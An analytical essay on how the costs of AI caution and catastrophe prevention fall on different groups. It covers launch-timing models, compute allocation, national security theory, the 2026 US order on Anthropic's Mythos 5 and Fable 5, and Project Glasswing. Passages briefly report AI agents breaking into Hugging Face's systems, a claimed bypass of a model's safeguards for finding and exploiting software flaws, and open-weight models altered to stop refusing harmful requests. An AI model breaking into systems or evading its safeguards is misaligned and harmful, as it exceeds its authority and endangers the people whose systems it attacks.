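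*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* made an earlier version of this complaint about how scientists had decided what risk of catastrophe was acceptable in physics experiments. Those in charge of the facilities chose which scientists to consult, and the scientists applied personal standards that might not match the opinions of the public or of risk experts.

Many of the numbers in the debate come from a narrow group. Shulman and Thornley estimate a total risk of at least 17 per cent over a century by combining three of Ord's estimates: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Some of the other figures they cite come from an online forecasting community and from attendees of a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. They also cite a broader survey of machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was a 5 per cent chance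 that AI leads to human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. But they admit that answers to an earlier survey of such researchers changed implausibly with slight changes in the wording of the questions.

One reply is that a claim doesn't become false because an unrepresentative group makes it. If only wealthy astronomers noticed an approaching asteroid, everyone would still have reason to listen to them. This reply works for questions of fact, such as how likely a pandemic is. It works less well for deciding which futures would be failures, or how much people should give up for a small reduction in risk, because astronomers have no special knowledge of either.

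Cremer and Kemp's proposals suggest another answer. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity could die out from ethical views about which future would be best, include a wider range of people, and make policy recommendations more democratic. That separation would keep the strongest part of the argument from extinction, which needs only the premise that people want to live.

Shulman and Thornley partly take this approach by leaving distant generations out of their main calculation and relying on what citizens would pay for safety. They expect the resulting policy to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. The case for this policy also depends less on the field's guesses than it might appear, since on their most cautious figures a $400 billion programme would break even if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points.

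Their case for preventing pandemics relies on past events, not a forecast of an unprecedented one. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that severe has happened about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of another by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than they expect their proposed pandemic measures to cost. Someone who distrusts every estimate of extinction risk could still accept this argument.

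Shulman and Thornley's calculation is a better reply to Cremer and Kemp within the United States than outside it. It includes only Americans' willingness to pay, although a global catastrophe would mostly kill people in other countries. They treat the lives saved abroad as a further reason to act, but do not include them in the total.

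## Who pays for slowing or restricting AI

The programme that Shulman and Thornley recommend would appear in the federal budget, where taxpayers could see how much they were paying for it. Slowing AI development or restricting access to AI mostly burdens people in less visible ways, such as making them wait longer for a treatment, pay more for a model, or do without one.

| Cost of caution | Who bears most of it | What it depends on |
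|---|---|---|
| Later medical advances | People who are old or seriously ill now | Whether AI would have produced treatments that reached them in time |
| Later economic growth | People on low incomes, for whom extra money matters most, and investors | How widely the gains would have spread |
| Less access to models | Users in the countries or jobs that a restriction covers | Whether they have a good substitute |
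| Compliance | Developers, and then their customers | How far developers can raise their prices |
| Less competition | Customers of the leading companies, and people who build products on cheap models | Whether the rule keeps rivals out |

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A safety team that costs $5 million a year is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one with sales of $50 billion. Users can also lose access. Critics of the European Union's AI Act complain that it delays the newest models for 450 million people, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Delay also benefits some people for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as a translator who keeps her job for another two years.

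### A year's delay for the young and the ill

The medical harm a person faces from delaying AI depends on how likely they are to die in the meantime. Suppose, for simplicity, that advanced AI would end all deaths from illness as soon as somebody launched it. Suppose also that launching it today would carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that waiting a year would remove that risk.

A healthy young adult has about a 0.1 per cent chance of dying in any year. This person's chance of survival is 99 per cent with an immediate launch and 99.9 per cent with a one-year delay, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. A seriously ill person with a 10 per cent yearly risk of death also has a 99 per cent chance with an immediate launch, but only a 90 per cent chance with the delay, a loss of 9 points. The delay lowers the risk of catastrophe equally for everyone, but it helps people whose yearly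 risk of death is below 1 per cent and harms those whose risk is higher.

Expected years of life give a fuller picture. Suppose that, without advanced AI, the young person would live another 60 years and the ill person another 10.

| Years left today if the launch succeeds | Young person's gain from waiting | Ill person's gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 10 (AI does nothing for illness) | +0.6 years | +0.1 years |
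| 80 and 20 | +0.7 years | −1.8 years |
| 1,400 each | +12.6 years | −126 years |

In the second row, an immediate launch gives the ill person a 99 per cent chance of 20 years, or 19.8 on average, while waiting gives a 90 per cent chance of 20 years, or 18. The two people's interests conflict only because of the assumption about medicine. If AI does nothing for illness, both should want to wait.

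Even an ill person who expects AI to cure diseases eventually may be better off if the launch is delayed. If the chance of a cure within the year is below about 9 per cent, an immediate launch makes this person less likely to survive the year. The chance could easily be that low, because a new drug has to be tested, manufactured and supplied to hospitals before it reaches a patient.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

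The figure of 1,400 years comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. A successful launch cuts everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching at once then raises life expectancy if

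(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The choice is harder when safety research lowers the risk over time, because waiting makes the launch safer but more people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly, since faster progress would make a long wait unnecessary. If progress is very slow, however, waiting barely reduces the risk. The best delay is also longer if people are reluctant to gamble with the years they already have, and shorter if life after the launch would be much better. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system,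 so in many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

These results are for the whole world's population. Bostrom recognises that old, sick or poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people do, because they have less to lose, and the old and the sick may not live to see a later launch. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should therefore usually favour an earlier date than someone who weights all benefits equally.

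Suppose 950 of 1,000 people face the young person's risk in the example and 50 face the ill person's. A year's delay saves 8.55 lives on average in the first group and loses 4.5 in the second, so neutral weighting favours waiting. If the ill are given an equity weight of 2, their loss counts as 9, and the weighted total favours launching now.

The prioritarian argument depends on who counts as worse off. If people with few years left do, the case for an early launch is stronger. Bostrom also considers the view that about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is much later. He rejects this view because he thinks extra years in old age seem worth little mainly when they come with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds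 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence early for the sake of the ill also risks the lives of young people who would be better off waiting. It isn't obvious that a sick person's claim to a chance of rescue justifies this, even if launching early would increase the total expected years of life.

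A second weakness is that Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would receive the benefits of superintelligence, including whether the leading country's citizens would gain more than others. His claim that poor people should want an earlier launch depends on the answers. An ill person with less than about a 9 per cent chance of getting the cure in time is better off with a later launch, and that chance is likely to be lowest where hospitals are scarce and patients cannot pay.

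The standpoint is also open to dispute, since people who care about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that an overall judgment would depend on other important factors too. One reply in the paper's discussion defends the standpoint on the grounds that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, caring little about people in other countries. This is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that the narrow view is right.

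People's opinions also don't always follow their personal interests. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has less time to wait than most people. Bostrom notes that a grandparent might favour a delay for a grandchild's sake, and a grandchild might favour speed for a grandparent's.

### Growth against survival

Income can divide people in much the same way as health does. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. He values a year of life for an average American at six times their yearly consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so another year of AI is worth having. At a 2 per cent risk the equivalent loss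 is 12 per cent, and it is best to stop at once.

Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, so the risk eventually stops being worth taking, even at 1 per cent a year. When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| How extra consumption affects wellbeing (1% yearly risk) | Best time to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
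| Each doubling adds the same amount | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| It adds less and less, up to a ceiling | 4.5 years | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| It approaches the ceiling faster | 2.4 years | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Economists use all three assumptions, so these results give little guidance on how much risk to accept. The cautious results also change if AI improves medicine and lowers death rates, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does.

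Jones points out that people with low incomes would be more willing to take risks for higher living standards. Under the assumption in the table's first row, a year of life for someone who consumes a tenth of the American average is worth about 3.7 times their yearly consumption. At a 2 per cent annual extinction risk, another year of AI brings this person an expected loss worth 7.4 per cent of their yearly consumption and a gain of 10 per cent. They would want to run the AI for 13 years, accepting a total extinction risk of about 23 per cent, while the average American would want to stop immediately.

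This calculation is a better guide to the direction of the disagreement than to its size. Under the second row's assumption, the formula implies that a year of life is worthless to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which is absurd. The model also has everyone sharing equally in the growth, but a farm worker whose wages stayed the same while investors grew richer would have no reason to accept any added risk.

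### Whose willingness to pay

Governments can also try to make AI safer without delaying it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a statistical life at $10 million, as American agencies typically do. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per head. His main case assumes a single 1 per cent extinction risk over a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of that removable portion. Under these assumptions, he finds it best to spend 15.8 per cent of national income every year for the decade. Spending at least 1 per cent is worthwhile in most of the cases he examines, even with no weight on future generations. Spending nothing is best in some cases where the risk is low and money does little to reduce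 it.

Jones calculates these figures for one hypothetical person with an average income, so he does not have to decide how to divide the cost among people with different incomes. In the United States, 1 per cent of national income is about $850 a person. Charging everyone that amount would take more than 4 per cent of a $20,000 income and about 0.4 per cent of a $200,000 income.

Shulman and Thornley make a similar case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. On estimates they find more reasonable than their cautious ones, the benefits of their programme are over 20 times its cost. They use one value for every American life, based largely on the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, so their weighting is close to neutral within the United States. This doesn't guarantee neutral incidence. If the cost were split equally, a $400 billion programme would cost each American about $1,210, and on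 the cautious figures it is worth about $1,960 to the average person. Anyone willing to pay less than about 62 per cent of that average would lose, and many of them would be poor.

Shulman and Thornley see a case for counting benefits to foreigners too, and point out that the Biden administration counted harm to other countries when it estimated the social cost of carbon. But foreigners might not gain if they had to help pay. If 9 billion people split $400 billion equally, each would pay about $44. The programme would be worth only about $13 to a person in Burundi, based on the value of a statistical life that Viscusi and Masterman calculated for that country. Countries in a coalition would therefore have to contribute unequally for all of them to gain.

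Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't automatically justify slowing AI, because their programme consists of things like vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens and arms control. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they list, about $300 billion is for biological risks and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. They warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of technologies that would improve and extend their lives.

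The benefits of a slowdown would have to outweigh those losses too. If it left the American economy 1 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been in each of the next ten years, it would cost about $2 trillion, discounted at 7 per cent a year. On the same cautious figures, the slowdown would have to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.3 percentage points to break even. It could well do so, but that would need separate evidence, and the total would still not show who had lost a treatment or a job.

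### Taking computing power from customers or from research

A company can also contribute to safety by moving some of its computing power, or compute, to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether that compute should come from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan's main case is a company that gives 45 per cent of its compute to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety. It is 18 months from building AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 per cent chance that humans lose control on the way. These figures rest partly on a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

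A regulator then allows customers to lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received over the 18 months. If all of the extra safety compute comes from customers at a constant rate, the share for safety rises to about 15 per cent and the risk falls to 58 per cent. Doing more of the safety work early cuts the risk to 51 per cent with the same loss of services.

Taking the compute from capability research also hurts customers, because it delays both better models and the day when the company finishes its research and can turn that compute over to them. Gan finds that this delay hurts customers more than giving up some service now if they could eventually use more than 63.5 per cent of all the company's compute. Below that share, some of the compute should come from capability research too.

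This answer can reverse if capability research already takes more than 64 per cent of the compute. Trimming it then causes little delay, so taking compute from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, however much customers could use later. The same is true if extra service quickly loses its value as customers get more of it. Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 point towards taking compute from capability research, because at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers.

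That 73 per cent includes people who use Anthropic's models for free, so research alone may take less than 64 per cent, as Gan acknowledges. Free use also matters for incidence, because a company that had to protect its paying customers might get the compute by cutting its free service, and people who could not afford a subscription would bear the loss. Gan's model cannot show this because it measures services with a single index and contains no prices. The same 11.5 per cent loss could mean slightly slower answers for everyone, or higher prices that banks could easily pay but schools could not.

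### The 2026 calls to slow down

AI company employees called for pacing AI development in a July 2026 letter, and Amodei did the same in his September essay. According to Gan, Amodei wants to use the time gained for safety research. Who loses from a slowdown would depend on how the industry carries it out. If companies slow capability research but keep selling their existing models, today's users lose nothing at first, but people who needed the later benefits do. If companies hold back a finished model, they and its would-be users lose immediately. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September leaves this choice open. Gan notes that it sets aside no compute for safety and does not specify whether any should be taken from customers or from capability research.

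People who work at leading AI companies are mostly well paid and of working age. Bostrom's and Jones's reasoning implies that such people should be more willing to wait than people who are poor or seriously ill. The employees' willingness to accept a delay is therefore weak evidence that everyone else has sufficient reason to accept it, though this is no evidence that the employees are wrong about the danger.

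Their proposals could also do harm that they do not intend. Bostrom thinks a pause could backfire, for example, if it exempts national security, which could move AI work from civilian companies to the military, where the public has less oversight. It could also backfire if a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban. The young would lose little from a delay of a few years, which might well save their lives, but on his assumptions they too would lose centuries of life under a permanent ban.

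### Do safety rules protect leading companies?

Some critics think leading American companies support safety rules partly because the rules would hold back cheaper rivals. Many of these rivals are Chinese developers of open-weight models. These developers publish each model's learned parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can download, change and run it. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models are a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

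Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the calls to slow down was "very suspicious". She thinks the companies have both real safety concerns and commercial worries. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many people in the industry are sincere, but he fears governments will let the companies form "a safety cartel". He prefers public rules like the EU's AI Act, which makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them and report serious incidents.

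Some of the companies' concerns have independent support, even though the companies have a stake in the outcome. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that people already share open-weight models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, and that misuse is hard to prevent once such a model is public. Closed models are dangerous too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company's motives matter most when only the company has the evidence, because outsiders then have to take its word.

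A rule made in good faith and for good reasons can still favour the leading companies. Suppose a law required every developer to keep its safeguards working after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. The law would in effect ban open-weight models, even though it applied to every developer.

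Many of the people who would lose that product live far from the companies in dispute. Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models because they are affordable and easy to adapt. Sunflower, a multilingual language model from Uganda, is built on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developer switched to Google's open-weight model Gemma for newer work. Gemma needs less computing power, fits on phones and can handle speech, which helps where many people cannot read.

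A ban on Chinese models alone would therefore leave this developer with a good substitute, but a ban on all powerful open-weight models might not. Ugandans would share in any reduction in catastrophic risk. They would also have to rent closed models from foreign companies or do without, and those companies would gain customers.

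## National security and the question of whose security

Governments that ban foreign AI models, or stop foreigners from using models built at home, usually appeal to national security, not the survival of humanity. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned in *“National Security” as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) that this phrase let people give almost any policy they favoured "an attractive and possibly deceptive name". One of his examples was the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route that was mainly an economic project. Its supporters mostly argued that it would help defence in wartime, and some opponents replied that an enemy could easily attack it.

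Wolfers described security as the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired. These values nearly always include independence and territory, and can include foreign investments, markets and prestige. A nation that acquires a military base to protect an earlier gain then has to protect the base too. Wolfers thought the survival of the major powers had seldom been at stake, so most of their security policy must have protected something else. More security also requires sacrifices, such as higher taxes or longer military service, and a small gain may not appeal to the people who bear most of the burden.

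He concluded that an appeal to national security means little until someone specifies how much security the nation should seek and by what means. In *The concept of security*, Baldwin (1997) expanded this into a list of questions: security for whom, for which values, how much, from what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. The referent of security is the answer to "for whom", meaning the person, group or institution that a measure aims to protect.

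Baldwin also argues that the value of a little more security depends on how much people already have. Others claim that security must come before everything else because nobody can enjoy anything without it. He replies that the same is true of air, water and food, yet no government spends its whole budget on water.

### The state and its citizens

In *Safety and security*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes the security of the state from the safety of its citizens, which the phrase "national security" conflates. The phrase suggests the integrity and power of the state as an institution, but a stronger state may or may not make ordinary citizens safer.

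Waldron calls the economists' description of security as a public good "a bit of a cheat". All citizens share the benefit of belonging to a nation that no enemy attacks, but they aren't necessarily equally safe. In Waldron's example, poor people in Israel were more exposed to terrorist attacks because they had to travel by bus. Governments may also act against threats to some people and neglect threats to others, or protect most people by endangering a few. If police shoot suspected terrorists on sight, anyone who looks like a suspect is in more danger.

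Waldron makes a similar point about trading liberty for security. In practice, most people may give up very little liberty while a few lose theirs altogether, although people often imagine that everyone gives up a little and becomes a little safer. He therefore asks how much liberty and how much security each group gains or loses.

Suppose a programme of searches and arrests cuts everyone's yearly chance of dying in a terrorist attack from 3 in a million to 2 in a million, but also gives each member of one minority a 1 in 100 chance of wrongful arrest. If 1 in 1,000 of those arrests ends in the person's death, the arrests add 10 in a million to each minority member's risk of death, while the reduction in terrorism removes only 1 in a million. The programme makes the majority safer but leaves the minority both less safe and less free.

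Waldron counts freedom from fear as part of security, which makes the problem harder. He asks what a government should do if locking up young men from a minority were the only way to calm a majority's irrational fears. Wolfendale gives a more definite answer in *Moral Security*, arguing that calming some citizens' fears of an unlikely threat cannot justify expensive policies that undermine other people's security and liberty.

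### Three uses of one software flaw

Security measures also differ in how they affect people outside the group they protect. Suppose country A spends 6 units to find a serious flaw in software that A, its ally B and its rival C all use. Protection from the flaw is worth 10 to each country. A can publish a fix for everyone, give the fix only to B, or tell nobody and use the flaw to break into C's systems. Breaking in would benefit A by 10 and harm C by 10.

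| What A does | Structure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a fix | Protection that spills over to others | +4 | +10 | +10 |
| Gives the fix only to B | Club good | +4 | +10 | 0 |
| Uses the flaw against C | Advantage over a rival | +4 | 0 | −10 |

A gains 4 in all three cases, so its officials could truthfully claim to have strengthened national security in each. Only the effects on B and C show whether other countries share the good.

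Who benefits within A also depends on what A does with the flaw, which illustrates Waldron's distinction between the state and its citizens. If A publishes the fix, its citizens are safer. If A uses the flaw against C, A's intelligence service learns C's secrets, but A's citizens keep using the flawed software.

An advantage over a rival may not last, either. If C spends 6 to find a flaw in A's systems and uses it in the same way, A loses 10 and C gains 10. Each country is now 6 worse off than when it started. Wolfers called this pattern the security dilemma, a term he took from John Herz. Other countries cannot reliably tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack, so one country's precautions lead its rivals to take their own. Wolfers thought governments could often avoid this by setting moderate targets and taking their opponents' security into account, unless they faced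 a country determined to attack.

If C is planning to invade B, breaking into C's systems might prevent the invasion, which would benefit B greatly. The same measure can therefore belong to more than one structure, depending on the danger it addresses.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model is especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic built a related model, Fable 5, to offer the public similar abilities with stronger safeguards. On 12 June 2026, the US government directed the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After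 Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes two legal grounds: the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards, find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. The trade publication Cybersecurity News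 (2026) traced the concerns to Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency.

Anthropic thought the danger was much smaller. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which was essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and saw a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. No tester had yet found a general way around the safeguards, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, hardly any company could release a new one. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

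Neither account settles the matter. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its product and was describing evidence that outsiders could not examine. The government may have known things it could not reveal, and Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government's concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. But the order applied to Canadians and Russians alike, including hospitals and armies. Mayer Brown says a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds had no precedent. Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. It says the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat.

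Access returned in stages:

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, as the government ordered | Closed to foreign nationals | Closed to foreign nationals |
| 12 to 26 June, in practice | Closed to all customers | Closed to all customers |
| From 26 June | Closed to all customers | Open to selected US organisations |
| After the withdrawal on 30 June | Open worldwide from 1 July | No export licence required |

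The release on 26 June covered organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports of around 100 such organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted these trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

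These measures combined all three structures. If the bypass would have helped criminals attack software used around the world, switching the models off protected people everywhere, including those who had never heard of Fable. But nationality is a poor guide to who poses that danger. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal could have kept the model while a Canadian hospital's security team lost it. The complete shutdown was more even-handed in this respect, because everyone lost the tool and got whatever protection came from its absence.

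Keeping the models away from Chinese and Russian intelligence services belongs to the third structure. The Chinese and Russian governments have no reason to welcome it as a shared good, although countries that fear them might.

The exemption of 26 June based access to Mythos 5 on a person's employer rather than their nationality. A British engineer could use the model at an approved American power company but not at a British one. This rule matches the risk better than one based on nationality would, because employers can check their staff and monitor how they use the model. It also gave American infrastructure access first, though only by four days, which probably made little difference to anyone's safety. A longer dispute could have left foreign networks without a defensive tool that American ones had.

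Waldron's method of listing gains and losses by group is hard to apply here. The losses are fairly easy to identify. Foreign employees could not use models their own company had built, and customers around the world lost a product without warning. One American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The gains depend on how many attacks the shutdown prevented, and nobody outside the government and the company has the evidence to estimate that.

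### Who can join Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

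On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members of Project Glasswing, in more than 15 countries. The first members were mainly large technology and security companies, as Capacity reported in *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). The second wave added operators of power, water, healthcare and communications systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the countries. Even if there were 20, about nine in ten of the world's countries would have no member.

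Anthropic says it leaves people out because no AI company that it knows of has safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. It expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and members can use that time to repair software before attackers get similar tools. Glasswing's exclusions may therefore protect the people they exclude, whereas a cinema excludes people so that they will buy tickets.

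That justifies limiting membership, but not any particular choice of members. Anthropic estimates that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on the electricity grid of a country of 10 million would fall far below that figure, even if it blacked out every home. As with the flood wall, protection goes first to the places with the most people. Small countries are therefore less likely to have members of their own, although they may benefit when large suppliers fix software that everyone uses.

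The programme is also small compared with the need. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, the programme's roughly 200 members are about one in a thousand of them.

### How far the patches reach

Outsiders therefore depend on what members fix. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that the company and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and argues that fixing them reduces risk for billions of people. Some of the benefits clearly reach outsiders. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, and anyone who installs that version gets the protection free. Other benefits go only to members and their customers, as when one partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent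 $1.5 million transfer.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which underpin the internet. Outsiders have the most to gain from this work, but it progressed the slowest.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious after checking | 1,094 |
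| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Known to be patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Across all severities, they had patched 6 per cent, or 97 of the 1,596 flaws on the dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some reports had skipped the checking stage at the maintainers' request.

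These figures are an early count. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that period remained. Some patches also appear without an announcement. But Anthropic accepts that the low number also reflects a shortage of people. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

Companies that fix their own software can move faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. The two totals come from different sets of flaws, so they don't give comparable success rates, but they suggest that software with a paying owner gets repaired sooner than widely used software without an owner. The $4 million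 in donations may therefore do more for outsiders than an equal sum in credits, because volunteers already had enough flaws to fix but lacked the time to write patches.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discovery of so many flaws but objected that almost none had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, because attackers could use them. Schneier still has a point, since outsiders cannot check how much protection they are getting. Holding a large stock of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous, because a spy agency that obtained it could gain an advantage over a rival from knowledge that Anthropic gathered to protect everyone.

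### Standards that security depends on

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that weaker AI safety standards would make the country less secure. Supporters of rapid military adoption of AI, by contrast, sometimes treat safety requirements as an obstacle to national security.

Engineers who build weapons systems and power stations use "safety" to mean preventing a system from harming people, the environment or important assets in a particular setting. They start with the most risk that society will accept, then assemble evidence, called a safety case, that the system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods for analysing such risks during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people for nuclear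 power.

Engineers can also set limits on how often a protective system may fail when people need it. The strictest of four standard levels allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times it is needed, while the loosest allows up to one in 10.

Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies have kept the vocabulary of this tradition while changing its meaning. The companies often use "safety" to refer to whether a model follows human intentions or has dangerous abilities. A company may argue in a safety case that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but not define catastrophe or state what probability of one is acceptable. A military official could mistake this for a traditional safety case and approve a system that fails established standards. Commercial models also give enemies new ways to attack, such as tampering with training data. Soldiers and civilians would then face more risk,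 and the state would be weaker.

The argument also concerns who decides. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and public institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies are now doing both. Starr also distinguished between a particular person's yearly chance of dying and the chance of a single event that kills many people. He believed that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the second because they want to preserve the regime. On his account, when a government chooses a measure of risk, it is partly choosing whose security to protect.

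Khlaaf and Myers West's case is strongest for equipment with a defined job, such as a system that identifies targets, and harder to apply to deliberate misuse of a general-purpose model. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, which would meet the strictest standard for a protective system. An attacker whose software makes 50,000 attempts would still expect to get through about five times. Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss many fears about future AI as speculative, but a reader can reject that judgment and still accept what they say about weapons.

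Their demand for an agreed limit applies to the June dispute. Anthropic thought a narrow bypass was an acceptable risk, and the Commerce Department acted as though it might not be. No legislature had decided how much of this kind of risk the public should accept, so the company and the department settled it between themselves.

### The position of middle powers

Middle powers, such as Britain, Canada and Japan, are countries with considerable wealth or influence that do not control the leading AI companies. They benefit when other countries' security measures also protect them. Their companies may be invited into a club, but they cannot be sure of staying in it.

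Britain can test advanced AI models, which most states cannot do. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and had earlier reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. But the June order made no general exception for allies, so as written it covered British testers, despite their expertise, along with everyone else outside the United States. Canadian employees' interests were raised in an American court only because they worked for an American company that sued.

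A country has less reason to depend on a foreign model if the model's home government might withdraw it. Suppose an American model is worth 10 units a year to a country's hospitals, but losing it suddenly would do 30 units of harm. An open-weight model is worth only 6, but nobody can take it away once the hospitals have a copy. The American model is the better choice only if the yearly chance of losing it is below about 13 per cent.

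Because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, a restriction meant to preserve an American lead over China could encourage America's allies to rely on Chinese technology. No one knows how many will do so, and the quick reversal in June may have reassured some of them. But Wolfers warned that a security policy could defeat itself by the reactions it provoked, and those reactions can come from allies as well as rivals.

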